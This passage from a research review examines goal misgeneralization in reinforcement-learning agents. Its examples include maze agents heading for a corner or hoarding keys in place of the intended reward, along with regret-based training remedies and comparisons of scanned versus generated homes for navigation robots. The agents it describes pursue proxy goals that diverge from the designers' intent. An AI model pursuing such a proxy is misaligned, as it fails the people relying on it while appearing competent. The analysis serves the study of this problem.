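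How wide the region must be depends on the game. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level was enough for agents to find them throughout the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a harder combination in their own maze game. Most training levels had the cheese exactly in the corner, and the rest had it within a limited region nearby. Ordinary training did badly at every region size. Methods that select high-regret levels sometimes produced agents that found cheese throughout the maze, even though it had always been in or near the corner during training.

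A single rearrangement is also a weak test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took agents from different training runs and tested each in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents succeeded at most positions but failed at others, so an experimenter who moved the cheese only once could easily have missed the failures.

### Proxies that depend on supply or time

The proxy can also be something the agent needs to earn the reward. In keys and chests, a game that Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019, an agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Keys were scarce, so collecting every key was a good way to open as many chests as possible. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last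 chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

Keys earned no reward themselves but were a means to it. The agent encountered them more often than the reward, which may be why it learned to value them. The test mazes contained the same kinds of objects as the training mazes, but in different proportions. Even a reconstruction that is faithful in every detail can have this problem if the real place had an unusual amount of something when the engineers scanned it.

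In Monster Gridworld, training lacked variation in episode length. Shah and colleagues put an agent on a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for colliding with a monster, unless it had a shield, in which case the monster and the shield disappeared. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well in that period as one that prefers them only when it needs them.

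The researchers trained some agents in episodes of 25 steps and others in episodes of 100 or 200, then tested all of them for 200 steps. The agents trained for 25 steps kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and got fewer apples. They still collected some apples, so their goal lay somewhere between the intended one and the proxy. The agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained for 200. The world and the rules for generating it were the same in every case. Similarly, if a robot practiced in an exact replica of a building but each run ended after five minutes, it would learn nothing about situations that arise only after an hour of work.

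An agent can also create the distinguishing situation itself. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn continuously in a grid of ten trees, where it earned reward by chopping them down and new trees appeared faster when more were standing. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. A scan made before a robot starts work would miss such changes because the robot has not yet caused them.

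### Which proxy an agent learns

When several cues fit the training data, the one a network uses depends on its tendencies and on chance. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In mazes where the agents could reach the gem without crossing the line, they went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102). They seemed to generalize by colour instead of shape.

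In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined this result by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They found that the original comparison was uneven because the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made line objects invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. So they built a simpler maze with equally visible objects in pure colours. Most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

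Then they replaced the red line with a green one, and many of the same agents chose the line. The agents receive an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green. An agent could learn to find the yellow line in either the red or the green grid. An agent that relied on the red grid would not see a green line well and would go to the yellow gem, while one that relied on the green grid would see both the line and the gem and might choose the line for its shape. Later tests partly supported this explanation. With plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its choice between a red line and a yellow gem.

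These agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on, yet fully capable agents preferred different objects. In a further batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one combined high skill with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. A comparison between one robot trained on scans and one trained on generated homes could therefore come out either way by luck. A reliable comparison would need many training runs on each side, and hundreds to detect rare outcomes.

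The original maze randomized its background textures throughout training, as roboticists do to make a policy ignore them. But the textures were unevenly spread across the three colours, and when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced them all with black, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. The random textures had apparently pushed agents towards one colour grid over the other. Randomizing an irrelevant property can thus influence which of the remaining cues an agent relies on, even if the agent learns to ignore the property itself.

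The preference for shape over colour among Brown and Young's maze agents is the opposite of the 2022 result. The two studies used different objects, colours and image sizes, so there is probably no general rule that colour or shape wins. Brown and Young instead tried to predict agents' choices from their training history. Their model describes an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, and simulates how training changes them. If the numbers start at zero and the agent trains on an object g, the model gives any other object x the value

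V(x) = V(g) × (x · SSᵀg) / (g · SSᵀg).

Here x and g list which features each object has, as ones and zeros. The matrix S, fitted to the agents' choices, determines how strongly each feature affects learning and how much learning about one feature carries over to others.

Suppose shape has a weight of 4 in SSᵀ, colour has a weight of 1, and there is no spillover between features. An agent trained on red crosses then values a blue cross 4/5 as much as a red cross, and a red ring 1/5 as much. If it next trains on black crosses, the cross shape already provides 4/5 of the value it needs, so there is little left to learn. Under the model's update rule, black gets a value of 0.04, whereas an agent trained on black crosses from the start would give it 0.2. Red keeps its value of 0.2, although red is no longer rewarded.

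The weights in this example are invented. The real model used one set of 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents and predicted their choices well. Parameters fitted only to agents with one training goal also worked for agents trained on two goals in sequence. A variant that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

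Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that testing many combinations of colours and shapes serves a similar purpose to repeating runs. That is reasonable for measuring average tendencies, but it would not show whether a particular agent was an outlier.

### The share of levels that corrects the goal

Langosco and colleagues did not test random coin placement in less than 2 percent of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, in three games modelled on the earlier ones and set in generated mazes of 13 × 13 cells. They tested agents on distinguishing levels to see which goal the agents pursued, and on ordinary levels to check their skills. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which agents stopped misgeneralizing under ordinary randomization,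 which trains them on levels drawn from a fixed mixture.

| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels they did badly at the intended goal but well at the proxy (reaching the corner, collecting the dish or piling up keys), so they had not simply lost skill. The results also show that a small share of counterexamples may not be enough to correct a goal. An engineer who put the lamp in another room in one home out of a thousand would have no reason, on this evidence, to be confident that the agent had learned the intended goal.

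The shares would not carry over unchanged to other tasks. In cheese on a dish, the agent receives the maze as a stack of grids that mark where things are. The researchers gave the dish six identical grids and the cheese only one, to make the dish the easier cue. With a single grid for each, every method was fairly robust even at small shares. Extra grids for the dish made ordinary randomization much more likely to fail. A proxy that is easy to perceive therefore needs more counterexamples, but a robot's camera image offers no comparable count of how many times it encodes an object such as a lamp.

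In cheese on a dish, agents with a share of 0.1 percent gradually stopped misgeneralizing when the researchers extended training past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

### Choosing levels by regret

Regret-based methods make better use of rare levels by showing them to the agent more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two, prioritized level replay (PLR) and ACCEL. PLR draws new levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on these levels, and PLR updates the estimates as the agent improves. ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used. In the main experiments, each copy involved twelve random changes, such as adding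 a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, none of which separated the goal from the proxy.

Suppose one maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner. An agent that heads for the corner scores well in the other 999, so those mazes have low regret and drop out of the collection, while the exception stays. ACCEL then produces versions of that maze with different walls and the cheese still away from the corner, and soon the agent is training mostly on mazes where heading for the corner fails.

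In cheese in the corner, every regret-based method prevented the failure when distinguishing levels had a 1 percent share, where ordinary randomization failed, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact knowledge of the best possible score in each level performed best. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. The extra sampling roughly doubled the running time, from about 40 to 80 minutes per agent in the two cheese games.

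Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible score in a level. Without that knowledge, the researchers estimated regret as the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the level minus its current average. This works in the cheese mazes, because an agent that usually goes to the corner will sometimes reach the cheese by chance, and that one success raises its highest score. The estimate failed badly in keys and chests. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent is unlikely to open them all quickly by chance. If an agent has never opened more than one of three chests and now usually opens one, its estimated regret is zero, and the software discards a level it should keep. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than both ordinary randomization and PLR. It apparently did worse than PLR because it had more freedom to reshape the collection of levels, so the wrong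 estimates did more damage.

To compute the exact best score for keys and chests, the researchers had to check 21,600 possible collection orders in every level. This computation would be far harder for robot tasks with many steps, such as tidying a kitchen. It is easier for finding a television, because the simulator stores the television's location and can calculate the shortest path to it. But the robot isn't given that location, so homes where the television is merely hard to find would also get high regret.

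Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current regret approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and propose one that identifies them better, especially in large environments. They aim to improve general performance. The same estimate could plausibly help with keys and chests, but a level can be challenging without distinguishing the goal from a proxy.

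Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the levels where the agent scored lowest, regardless of what score was possible. In the game cheese in the corner, mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese made up around 80 percent of the collection for most training mixtures, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary generated levels. The agents rarely received a reward and did not learn to solve even normal mazes.

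### When no training level separates the goals

When the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, PLR has no useful levels to replay, and ACCEL needs edits that can create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested a version of ACCEL whose last edit moved the cheese to a random place or, in keys and chests, randomly made either keys or chests scarce. Whether it used estimated or exact regret, this version filled its collection with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization, even when the original training distribution had none.

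The type of edit mattered more than whether the mazes were edited at all. In another version, the last edit reset the cheese's position, placing it in the corner as often as the original distribution did. This version was less robust than the one that never moved the cheese, because the reset kept turning the few useful mazes back into ordinary ones.

Reconstructed homes resemble the case of zero whenever the real home kept two things together. Software could edit a scan in the same way, by moving furniture and lamps at random and keeping the arrangements where the robot does badly. This would work only if the furniture and lamps in the scan could be moved, and in a raw scan they can't.

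For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to methods used after training. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reuses CoinRun to study agents that ask a supervisor for help when they are uncertain. The coin is at the far right in training and elsewhere in testing. Each request takes up the supervisor's time, so the agent has to ask selectively. It also has to detect that something is unusual, which may be difficult in a home where every object is familiar and only the arrangement is new.

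## Indoor navigation: generated, randomized and scanned homes compared

The coin test could be adapted to homes by training comparable robots in randomized and reconstructed homes, with the same proxy in both. Researchers would then move the proxy away from the goal and record where each robot stopped. A brief search of preprints found no such study. Several studies compare training in generated, randomized and scanned homes, but they measure success at finding objects, which depends on both a robot's skill and its goal.

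In the closest experiment, *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (2024), researchers made wall colour a clue to the target during training, and the agent learned to search for the colour. They did not compare these homes with reconstructed ones. The usual remedy is to randomize the colours, but the researchers note that this requires changing the simulator, which can be difficult when its homes are scans of real places. They instead varied the features that the network extracts from its images.

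The missing measurement would be easy to make wherever software can move the objects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made theirs by scoring trained agents with the proxy's reward, which they had never used in training. A navigation simulator already tracks where a robot stops, so researchers could count stops at lamps as easily as stops at televisions.

### Recreated houses against generated ones

Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, asked whether a few realistic houses train better agents than many generated ones. Most of their 211 houses are recreations of real houses, drawn by realtors in an online design tool. Professional artists modelled the furniture, usually on particular products. The reconstruction is loose because nobody scanned the houses, so a realtor may have chosen where a given lamp stands.

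The agents had to find beds, chairs, sofas, televisions, plants and toilets. They processed camera images with CLIP, a pretrained image network that stayed fixed, and learned everything else by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three agents on each collection until their performance levelled off, then tested them in unfamiliar buildings from two sets of real scans: HM3DSem, the labelled part of Habitat-Matterport 3D, and Matterport3D, which includes some public and commercial buildings. The table gives success rates in percent.

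| Training homes | HM3DSem | Matterport3D |
|---|---|---|
| 122 generated by ProcTHOR | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 generated by ProcTHOR | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| 122 recreated houses | 19.2 | 14.4 |
| 56 Matterport3D scans | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| 145 HM3DSem scans | 48.1 | 30.8 |

Agents trained in the 122 recreated houses did better in both sets than agents trained in 10,000 generated ones. One passage of the paper gives 12.6 instead of 14.4 percent for Matterport3D, which would not change the order. To separate realism from quantity, Khanna and colleagues picked 122 ProcTHOR houses that matched the recreated ones as closely as possible in floor area. Agents trained in these did about half as well in HM3DSem as agents trained in the recreated houses. Going from 122 generated houses to 10,000 added only about three points.

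Agents trained on scans did far better still, but they had large advantages. The HM3DSem agents had 7.25 million training episodes, against 122,000 for the recreated houses, and their test buildings came from the same collection, with the same kinds of holes and other scan defects. In a fairer comparison, agents trained on one set of scans and tested on the other succeeded 31 to 32 percent of the time, still well ahead of agents trained on the recreated houses.

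Training in the recreated HSSD houses did not prepare agents better for every test environment. Agents trained in the 10,000 generated ProcTHOR houses succeeded in 31.5 percent of trials in HSSD houses, while agents trained in HSSD houses succeeded in 9.6 percent of trials in ProcTHOR houses. The recreated houses therefore give an advantage in buildings that resemble them more than they resemble ProcTHOR houses.

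### What "realistic" meant

Khanna and colleagues measured that resemblance in two ways. For appearance, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which is small when two sets of images look alike to a standard image network. The distance from scanned homes in Habitat-Matterport 3D was 65 for images of the recreated houses and 89 for ProcTHOR images. It was 18 for Gibson, another collection of scans, so even the recreated houses looked much less like the Habitat-Matterport scans than Gibson's scans did.

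The other measure matters more for proxies, because it records which objects occur together. The researchers took 28 common kinds of object, such as televisions and table lamps, and counted two objects as occurring together if their centres were less than a metre apart. They then ranked the pairs by frequency in each collection and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same pairs were common in both collections, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation with HM3DSem was 0.22 for the recreated houses and 0.08 for ProcTHOR. The researchers also grouped objects that tended to occur together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with the groups in the scans was 0.40 for the recreated houses and 0.14 for ProcTHOR.

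So the recreated houses had more realistic pairings, though 0.22 is still a weak correlation. This may well have helped the agents, but it doesn't suggest that they learned the intended goal, since a lamp-seeking robot also does well in homes that resemble its training homes. Training in generated homes with the wrong pairings could lower such a robot's success rate more than training in realistic houses would, so the realistic houses could produce higher success rates for reasons unrelated to the goal.

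The gap almost disappeared when the researchers continued training the agents on HM3DSem scans. Agents first trained in the recreated houses then succeeded in 48.2 percent of trials, those first trained in 10,000 generated houses in 48.3 percent, and those trained only on the scans in 48.1 percent. The recreated houses kept a small lead over the generated ones in path efficiency, with an SPL of 23.1 against 21.8. It is unknown whether the agents' goals also converged. Brown and Young's maze agents still valued features of an earlier goal to some degree after training on a new one. Test homes from the same collection as the training scans may contain few situations that would reveal a similar leftover preference.

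Khanna and colleagues classified 100 randomly chosen failures of an agent trained first on the recreated houses and then on scans. In 33 it never explored part of the house, and in 13 it saw the target clearly but didn't go to it. In 19 it stopped at the wrong object, such as a green toy instead of a plant. In another 6 it stopped at a similar kind of object, such as an armchair instead of a sofa.

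The agent failed in about half the trials and stopped at a wrong object in roughly one trial in eight. Some of these stops could be goal misgeneralization. An agent that seeks green things would stop at a green toy, but so would an agent that seeks plants and mistook the toy for one, and the count doesn't distinguish the two. We also have no matching count for agents trained in generated houses, so the failures don't show whether either kind of training made wrong stops rarer.

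### Rooms rebuilt from scans

*METASCENES* (2025) stays closer to real places by rebuilding 706 rooms from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans. For each scanned object, including small ones, the researchers gathered candidate 3D models. Annotators chose the best match and placed it where the original was in the scan. The rebuilt rooms keep the real arrangement, but software can move each object separately.

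The researchers trained one type of navigation agent on ProcTHOR houses, on the rebuilt rooms, or on both. The agent learned by imitating shortest paths to the target rather than from reward. It can still learn a proxy goal this way, as it could from reward, because a shortest path to a television is also a good path to the lamp beside it.

In rebuilt rooms held out of training, the agent succeeded in 51.2 percent of trials after training on ProcTHOR, 52.6 percent after training on other rebuilt rooms and 51.4 percent after training on both. In ten rooms from ScanNet++, a separate scan collection, the figures were 45.3, 50.7 and 46.7 percent. These three percentages fit any multiple of 75 trials, and if there were 150 trials, the rebuilt rooms' lead over ProcTHOR would be eight successes. The results have no error bars. The difference in path efficiency was larger. SPL in the ScanNet++ rooms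 was 44.3 after training on the rebuilt rooms and 37.6 after ProcTHOR. Shorter paths are a sign of navigation skill, but they don't establish that the agent learned the intended goal, because a robot can also take a short path to the wrong object.

The paper's results give little support to its conclusion that ProcTHOR is more likely to cause overfitting. The ProcTHOR agent did almost equally well in the rooms that the other agents had trained in (52.4 percent) and in the held-out rooms (51.2 percent), both of which were new to it. The agent trained in the rebuilt rooms fell from 58.0 to 52.6 percent between the same two sets, so this agent had learned something specific to its training rooms. The test rooms, apparently including those from ScanNet++, had also gone through the same conversion as the rebuilt training rooms, which would favour an agent used to converted rooms.

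Adding ProcTHOR to the reconstructed rooms lowered success in new rooms by one point in the held-out set and four points in ScanNet++. If the total amount of training stayed the same, this may be because the agent spent less time in reconstructed rooms. On this evidence, engineers can't assume that mixing generated and reconstructed homes combines the benefits of both.

### The same furniture, arranged or scattered

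HSSD and the rebuilt rooms differ from ProcTHOR in both how the objects look and how they are arranged. *SceneBloom* (Liu, Qin and Wan, 2026) came closer to separating the two. Its software uses an image generator to draw plausible groups of furniture, such as a table with its chairs. It then rebuilds each picture in 3D from a library of models and corrects collisions without breaking up the group.

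They compared these realistic generated houses with three alternatives. In a randomized version of the same houses, software moved every piece of floor furniture, along with anything on it, to a random position and angle within its room. In another version, a language model planned the layout in text. The last set was scans of real homes from Habitat-Matterport 3D. Every set supplied 40, 80 or 120 houses, and every agent trained for two million steps.

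The agent builds a map of labelled objects as it moves, and training affects only the part that decides where to search. The labels came from the simulator during training, and during testing from a network that had already learned to recognize objects in ordinary photographs. So no agent could have learned what a television looks like from its training homes. The table shows success rates in percent over 1,000 trials in 36 scanned homes, averaged over three training runs.

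| Training homes | 40 houses | 80 houses | 120 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic generated houses | 34.7 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Layouts planned in text | 34.0 | 34.1 | 34.4 |
| Real scans | 33.7 | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Same furniture at random | 32.5 | 32.7 | 33.5 |

An agent with no training succeeded in 29.7 percent of trials, so most of the performance came from the map and the recognition network. Averaged over the three sizes, the realistic houses added 5.6 points, real scans 3.3 and randomized furniture 3.2. Real scans and randomized furniture were therefore about equal for success in unfamiliar scanned homes in this experiment, although scans did better with 40 houses and randomized furniture did better with 120.

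Agents trained in generated houses did better than those trained in scans of real ones, which is surprising because the generated layouts are less realistic. On Liu and colleagues' measure of the distance between layouts, real rooms from held-out buildings score about zero against Matterport3D, while the generated rooms score 0.18. They suggest that the generated houses gave the agents more complete searches to learn from. During training, agents ended 92 percent of episodes in these houses by choosing to stop, compared with 75 percent in the scans, where more episodes ran out of time. This gap appeared at every starting distance. Real homes may be harder to learn in, even if they better represent where the robot will work.

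Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned an agent that another team had already trained to find objects named in words. Each generated set now had 120 single rooms, and the test was 864 trials in scanned homes, with kinds of target the agents had not trained on. The original agent succeeded in 48.3 percent of trials. The success rate was 48.6 percent after fine-tuning on realistic rooms, 48.2 percent after randomized rooms and 47.6 percent after 142 real scans. The best result beat the original agent by fewer than three trials. The comparison is also not even, because the agent had seen the 142 scans before but not the generated rooms.

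A harder set of rooms made more difference. Real homes often hide the target behind walls and furniture, so the researchers added a zone of tall wardrobes to each generated room. The agent then couldn't see the target after a full turn on the spot in 16 percent of training episodes, up from 1 percent before, compared with 59 percent in the real test homes. Success rose to 49.5 percent. When the researchers kept the wardrobes but scattered the other furniture, targets were hidden slightly more often, yet success was only 48.3 percent. Hiding the target was evidently not enough by itself, although the two results differed by about ten trials.

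Label errors affected these scores too. The researchers inspected every target in the test and found 86 trials with no correctly labelled target. They then discarded 233 trials with doubtful labels, such as a mirror labelled as a picture. A robot that ignores such a mirror and looks for a picture has the intended goal but still fails the trial. On the remaining 631 trials, the realistic rooms with wardrobes led the randomized ones by one point, and fine-tuning on scans scored slightly better than no fine-tuning, whereas it had scored slightly worse before the trials were removed.

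### Recognition, layout, blocked floors or the goal

Better object recognition probably explains much of the HSSD result. Agents in that study learned from images, and scans were by far the best training homes. In Liu and colleagues' from-scratch experiment, agents learned nothing about how objects look from the training homes, and scans had no advantage over randomized homes. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, because the two studies differ in many other ways, including the amount of training.

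HSSD's smaller comparisons point in the same direction. Khanna and colleagues also trained agents in iTHOR, a set of single rooms that uses the same object models as ProcTHOR. Although these agents had never trained in a multi-room building, they succeeded in 30 percent of trials in ProcTHOR houses, three times as often as agents trained in the recreated houses. Training with the same objects apparently helped more than training on house layouts.

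A change in appearance alone can sharply lower an agent's success. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained eight types of agent in single ProcTHOR houses, then changed one visual property at a time while keeping the layout fixed. New materials on the walls, floors and ceilings lowered average success from 94 to 66 percent, with every object still in place. Adding clutter made no difference. An agent trained in one house with unchanging walls can easily come to depend on how they look, so agents trained in 10,000 varied houses would presumably suffer less.

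Srivastava and colleagues also replaced the target with a different model of the same kind of object. The success rate of one agent that had learned directly from images fell from 94 to 58 percent, so it had partly tied the goal to a particular object's appearance. Most of the others still succeeded at least 82 percent of the time. They may have recognized the new object, or they may have remembered where the old one stood, since the target never moved. An agent that had learned to go to the corner where the target stood would have passed every version of this test. It didn't have to stop there, because an episode counted as a success once the target was in view and within 1.5 metres.

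Recognition can fail again when an agent moves from a scanned home to a physical one. Robohub's *Visual navigation to objects in real homes* describes trials in six homes. An agent that had learned to turn images directly into movements succeeded 77 percent of the time in simulation but 23 percent in the real homes, a drop the researchers attributed to the difference between simulated and real images. A modular agent, which handles tasks such as recognition and route planning in separate parts, reached 90 percent. AIhub's *Navigating to objects in the real world* (2023), which covers the same study, adds that agents make different errors in simulation and in reality. The training world that works best in scanned test homes may therefore not work best on a robot.

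Liu and colleagues think knowledge of where things usually stand best explains their result, because scattering the furniture removed the advantage over real scans. *NaviScale* (2026) supports the idea that layouts are worth learning apart from images. The researchers trained a system to complete partial maps of homes, using 192,000 maps derived from 24,000 real floor plans. When they held the number of maps fixed, using more distinct floor plans worked better than refurnishing the same plans or adding more routes through them. This suggests that training on many real homes is better than training on many versions of a few, at least for learning to search.

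But scattering furniture can also divide the floor into areas the robot can't move between. In the sets of 80 houses, the largest connected area covered 98 percent of the walkable floor in the realistic houses and 87 percent in the randomized ones. Among the single rooms used for fine-tuning, 37 percent of the randomized rooms and 1 percent of the realistic ones had a divided floor. The software starts an episode only if the robot can reach the target, so in a divided room the robot always starts on the target's side and has less to search. The agents from randomized homes may have done worse because they had practised shorter searches, rather than because the furniture was placed unrealistically.

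The data do not separate these two explanations. The text-planned layouts fell between the realistic and randomized houses on both measures, with 14 percent of rooms divided and intermediate success rates in every from-scratch comparison. A clean test would place furniture at random but discard any arrangement that divides the floor. If agents trained in the remaining houses caught up with those trained in realistic ones, that would show that blocked floors were the cause.

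A better-learned goal could have contributed to the HSSD and *METASCENES* results, but neither study moved a suspected proxy away from the target or counted stops at the proxy. Liu and colleagues' study best isolates the effect of layout but provides the least evidence about goals, because the agent had little opportunity to learn a proxy, such as a lamp, in place of the target. The part of the agent that learned from the homes only chose where to search, and a separate network identified objects such as televisions. In the fine-tuning experiment, the agent received an outline of the target in its camera image.

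### Regularities that help until a home is unusual

A learned layout is useful in the homes it describes. Zhang (2023), in *Layout Based Causal Inference for Object Navigation*, found that experience from training helps an agent guess where the target is when the new home is laid out similarly, and hurts when the layout differs a lot. The proposed remedy measures the difference during the search and adjusts the influence of experience accordingly. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the agent expected and what it now believes after looking around:

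D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where Q(x) is the probability that training gave to layout x, and P(x) is the probability after observing the new home.

Suppose that training leads a robot to put a 90 percent chance on the television being in the living room and 10 percent on the bedroom. In most homes, what it sees fits this, and D stays near zero. In one home, it sees things that reverse the two probabilities. D is then 0.9 log₂ 9 − 0.1 log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits, and the robot should rely less on its experience. (The numbers are invented, and the original method works with the layout of many objects.)

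An agent can use the same regularity without having a wrong goal. One robot might go to the sofa first because televisions are usually nearby, look around, and carry on to the next room if there isn't one. Another might go to the sofa and stop there, facing the same way as the sofa. In ordinary homes the two robots have almost identical behavior and success rates. If the family keeps its television in the kitchen, the first robot still finds it after a detour, so its SPL falls but its success rate doesn't. The second robot fails every time. However, the first robot may run out of time on a long search, so a failed trial is evidence of a proxy goal only if the robot stopped at the sofa.

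No study here reports such a test, though HSSD's houses and the rebuilt ScanNet rooms would both allow it, since their objects are separate models. With raw scans, researchers have had to add objects instead. *THDA* (Maksymets, 2021) started with an agent that had memorized the layouts of its scanned training homes. The agent succeeded in 94 percent of trials in those homes and 8 percent in new ones. The researchers then inserted scanned household objects, such as mugs and pliers, at arbitrary places in the homes and made them targets. Together with other changes, including a reward for exploring until the target came into view, this raised the best success rate on a standard test from 14 to 27 percent.

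The insertions combine reconstruction with randomization by placing targets at random positions in real buildings. An agent that uses the room to decide where to stop will miss a mug that could be anywhere, so training penalizes doing so. But the scanned beds and televisions stay where they were, along with whatever stands next to them. Maksymets measured success in new homes, which does not show whether an agent that has learned to look for the mug itself also looks for the television itself or still goes to the lamp.

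## Exact replicas against varied copies of the same place

In *Phone2Proc* (December 2022), Deitke and colleagues trained one agent in an exact replica of a real apartment and another in varied copies of it, then ran both on a physical robot in the real rooms. They also rearranged the rooms after training, which none of the studies comparing scanned and generated homes did. They still mainly measured success, but for one failed trial they reported what the robot saw when it stopped.

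### Three agents with the same start

Every agent started as the same network, which had already learned object-goal navigation in 10,000 generated ProcTHOR houses. It receives only camera images and the name of the target, with no depth sensor, map or record of its position. At each step it moves forward 25 centimetres, turns 30 degrees, tilts the camera, or ends the search with a "done" action.

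Deitke and colleagues then continued the training in three ways. The generic agent spent another five million steps in the ProcTHOR houses. The replica agent, which they call RECON, trained only in the hand-built replica of the apartment. For the third approach, they trained a separate agent for each test place, using 1,000 varied copies of that place generated from a phone scan.

The scan fixes only the walls, doors, windows and large furniture, and the software randomizes the rest in each copy. In the apartment with the lamp, the scan recorded 14 of the 51 objects. Even the scanned objects look different from copy to copy. A table may be a coffee table in one copy and a dining table in another, and the television may be a flat screen or an old box-shaped set. Clutter blocks different paths in different copies, which discourages the agent from memorizing a single route.

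### Success before anyone moved the furniture

The researchers tested the robot, which was about 60 centimetres tall, in five places: a three-room apartment, a six-room apartment, the apartment that had a replica, a conference room and a cafeteria. Each agent had 15 trials in each place, one for every combination of five targets and three starting points. The usual targets were an apple, a bed, a sofa, a television and a vase. Agents trained in varied copies succeeded in 53 of 75 trials (70.7 percent), and the generic agent succeeded in 26 (34.7 percent).

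Familiarity with the building could explain this whole difference. When looking for large objects, agents trained in varied copies seemed to orient themselves by furniture in the scan and then go straight to the right room. When lost, they often returned to a large object they knew and started again from there. An agent with a proxy goal would benefit from this skill as much as one with the intended goal.

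The paper's statistical analysis understates the difference. Deitke and colleagues report that training in varied copies multiplied the odds of success by 1.39 (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 1.62). Odds are successes divided by failures, so the raw counts give odds of 53/22 = 2.41 for varied copies and 26/49 = 0.53 for generic training, a ratio of about 4.5. A ratio of 1.39 would have raised the generic agent's success rate from 34.7 percent to only about 42 percent.

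Their analysis adjusted for the target and the place, but this can't explain the discrepancy. Both agents faced the same targets in the same places, and adjustment in such a balanced comparison normally moves an odds ratio further from 1. More likely, the software fitted a linear model of the success rate instead of the logistic model described in the paper. The 1.39 comes from exponentiating a coefficient of 0.33, which is close to the raw difference of 0.36 between the two success rates. The width of the interval also fits a difference in rates. If so, the coefficient means a gain of about 33 percentage points, and exponentiating it was a mistake.

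A smaller comparison included an agent trained on 80 scans of other people's homes. In nine trials in the real apartment that had been replicated, this agent and the generic agent each succeeded three times, while the agent trained in varied copies succeeded seven times. Training on scans had a clear advantage over training on ProcTHOR houses when the test homes were also scans, but it showed no advantage in this test on a physical robot. Nine trials are too few to detect a moderate advantage, and the scan-trained agent started from a different network than the other two.

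The agent trained in an exact replica of the apartment had a 100 percent success rate in that simulation. In the real apartment, with everything in its usual place, it succeeded in 11 of 15 trials (73.3 percent), as did the agent trained in varied copies. The replica took an artist five days to build, while the varied copies required only a few minutes of scanning, yet the replica gave no visible advantage in this test.

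The two agents failed differently, however. Deitke and colleagues list the length of every trial, and the replica agent's four failures all reached the 250-step limit, which means it ran out of time rather than choosing "done" in the wrong place. No trial of the agent trained in varied copies lasted that long, so its four failures presumably ended when it chose "done" in the wrong place. In the unchanged apartment, then, this agent made more of the errors that could come from a wrong goal.

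They could equally come from poor recognition. Across all the places, agents trained in varied copies failed most often by mistaking one object for another. In the six-room apartment, the robot several times mistook a covered couch for a bed. In the cafeteria, it mistook spare water cooler jugs for a vase. The software had only six 3D models of vases to put in the copies, so the agent may have learned a loose idea of what a vase is.

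### The apartment after rearrangement

The researchers then changed the apartment in five ways. They moved objects by 1.5 metres, put clutter on the floor, shifted the chairs, pushed the dining furniture closer to the wall, and had people walk around during the trial. The agents had to find a vase in the test with moved objects and the television in the other four. The replica agent failed under every change, while the agent trained in varied copies coped with all of them. The generic agent did badly throughout, but it had already failed to find the television in the unchanged apartment.

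These results rest on very few trials. Of the study's 234 physical trials, 150 went to the comparison in five places, 45 to a test with altered camera settings, 15 to the replica agent in the undisturbed apartment, and 9 to the scan-trained agent. That leaves 15 trials for five disturbances and three agents, or about one for each combination.

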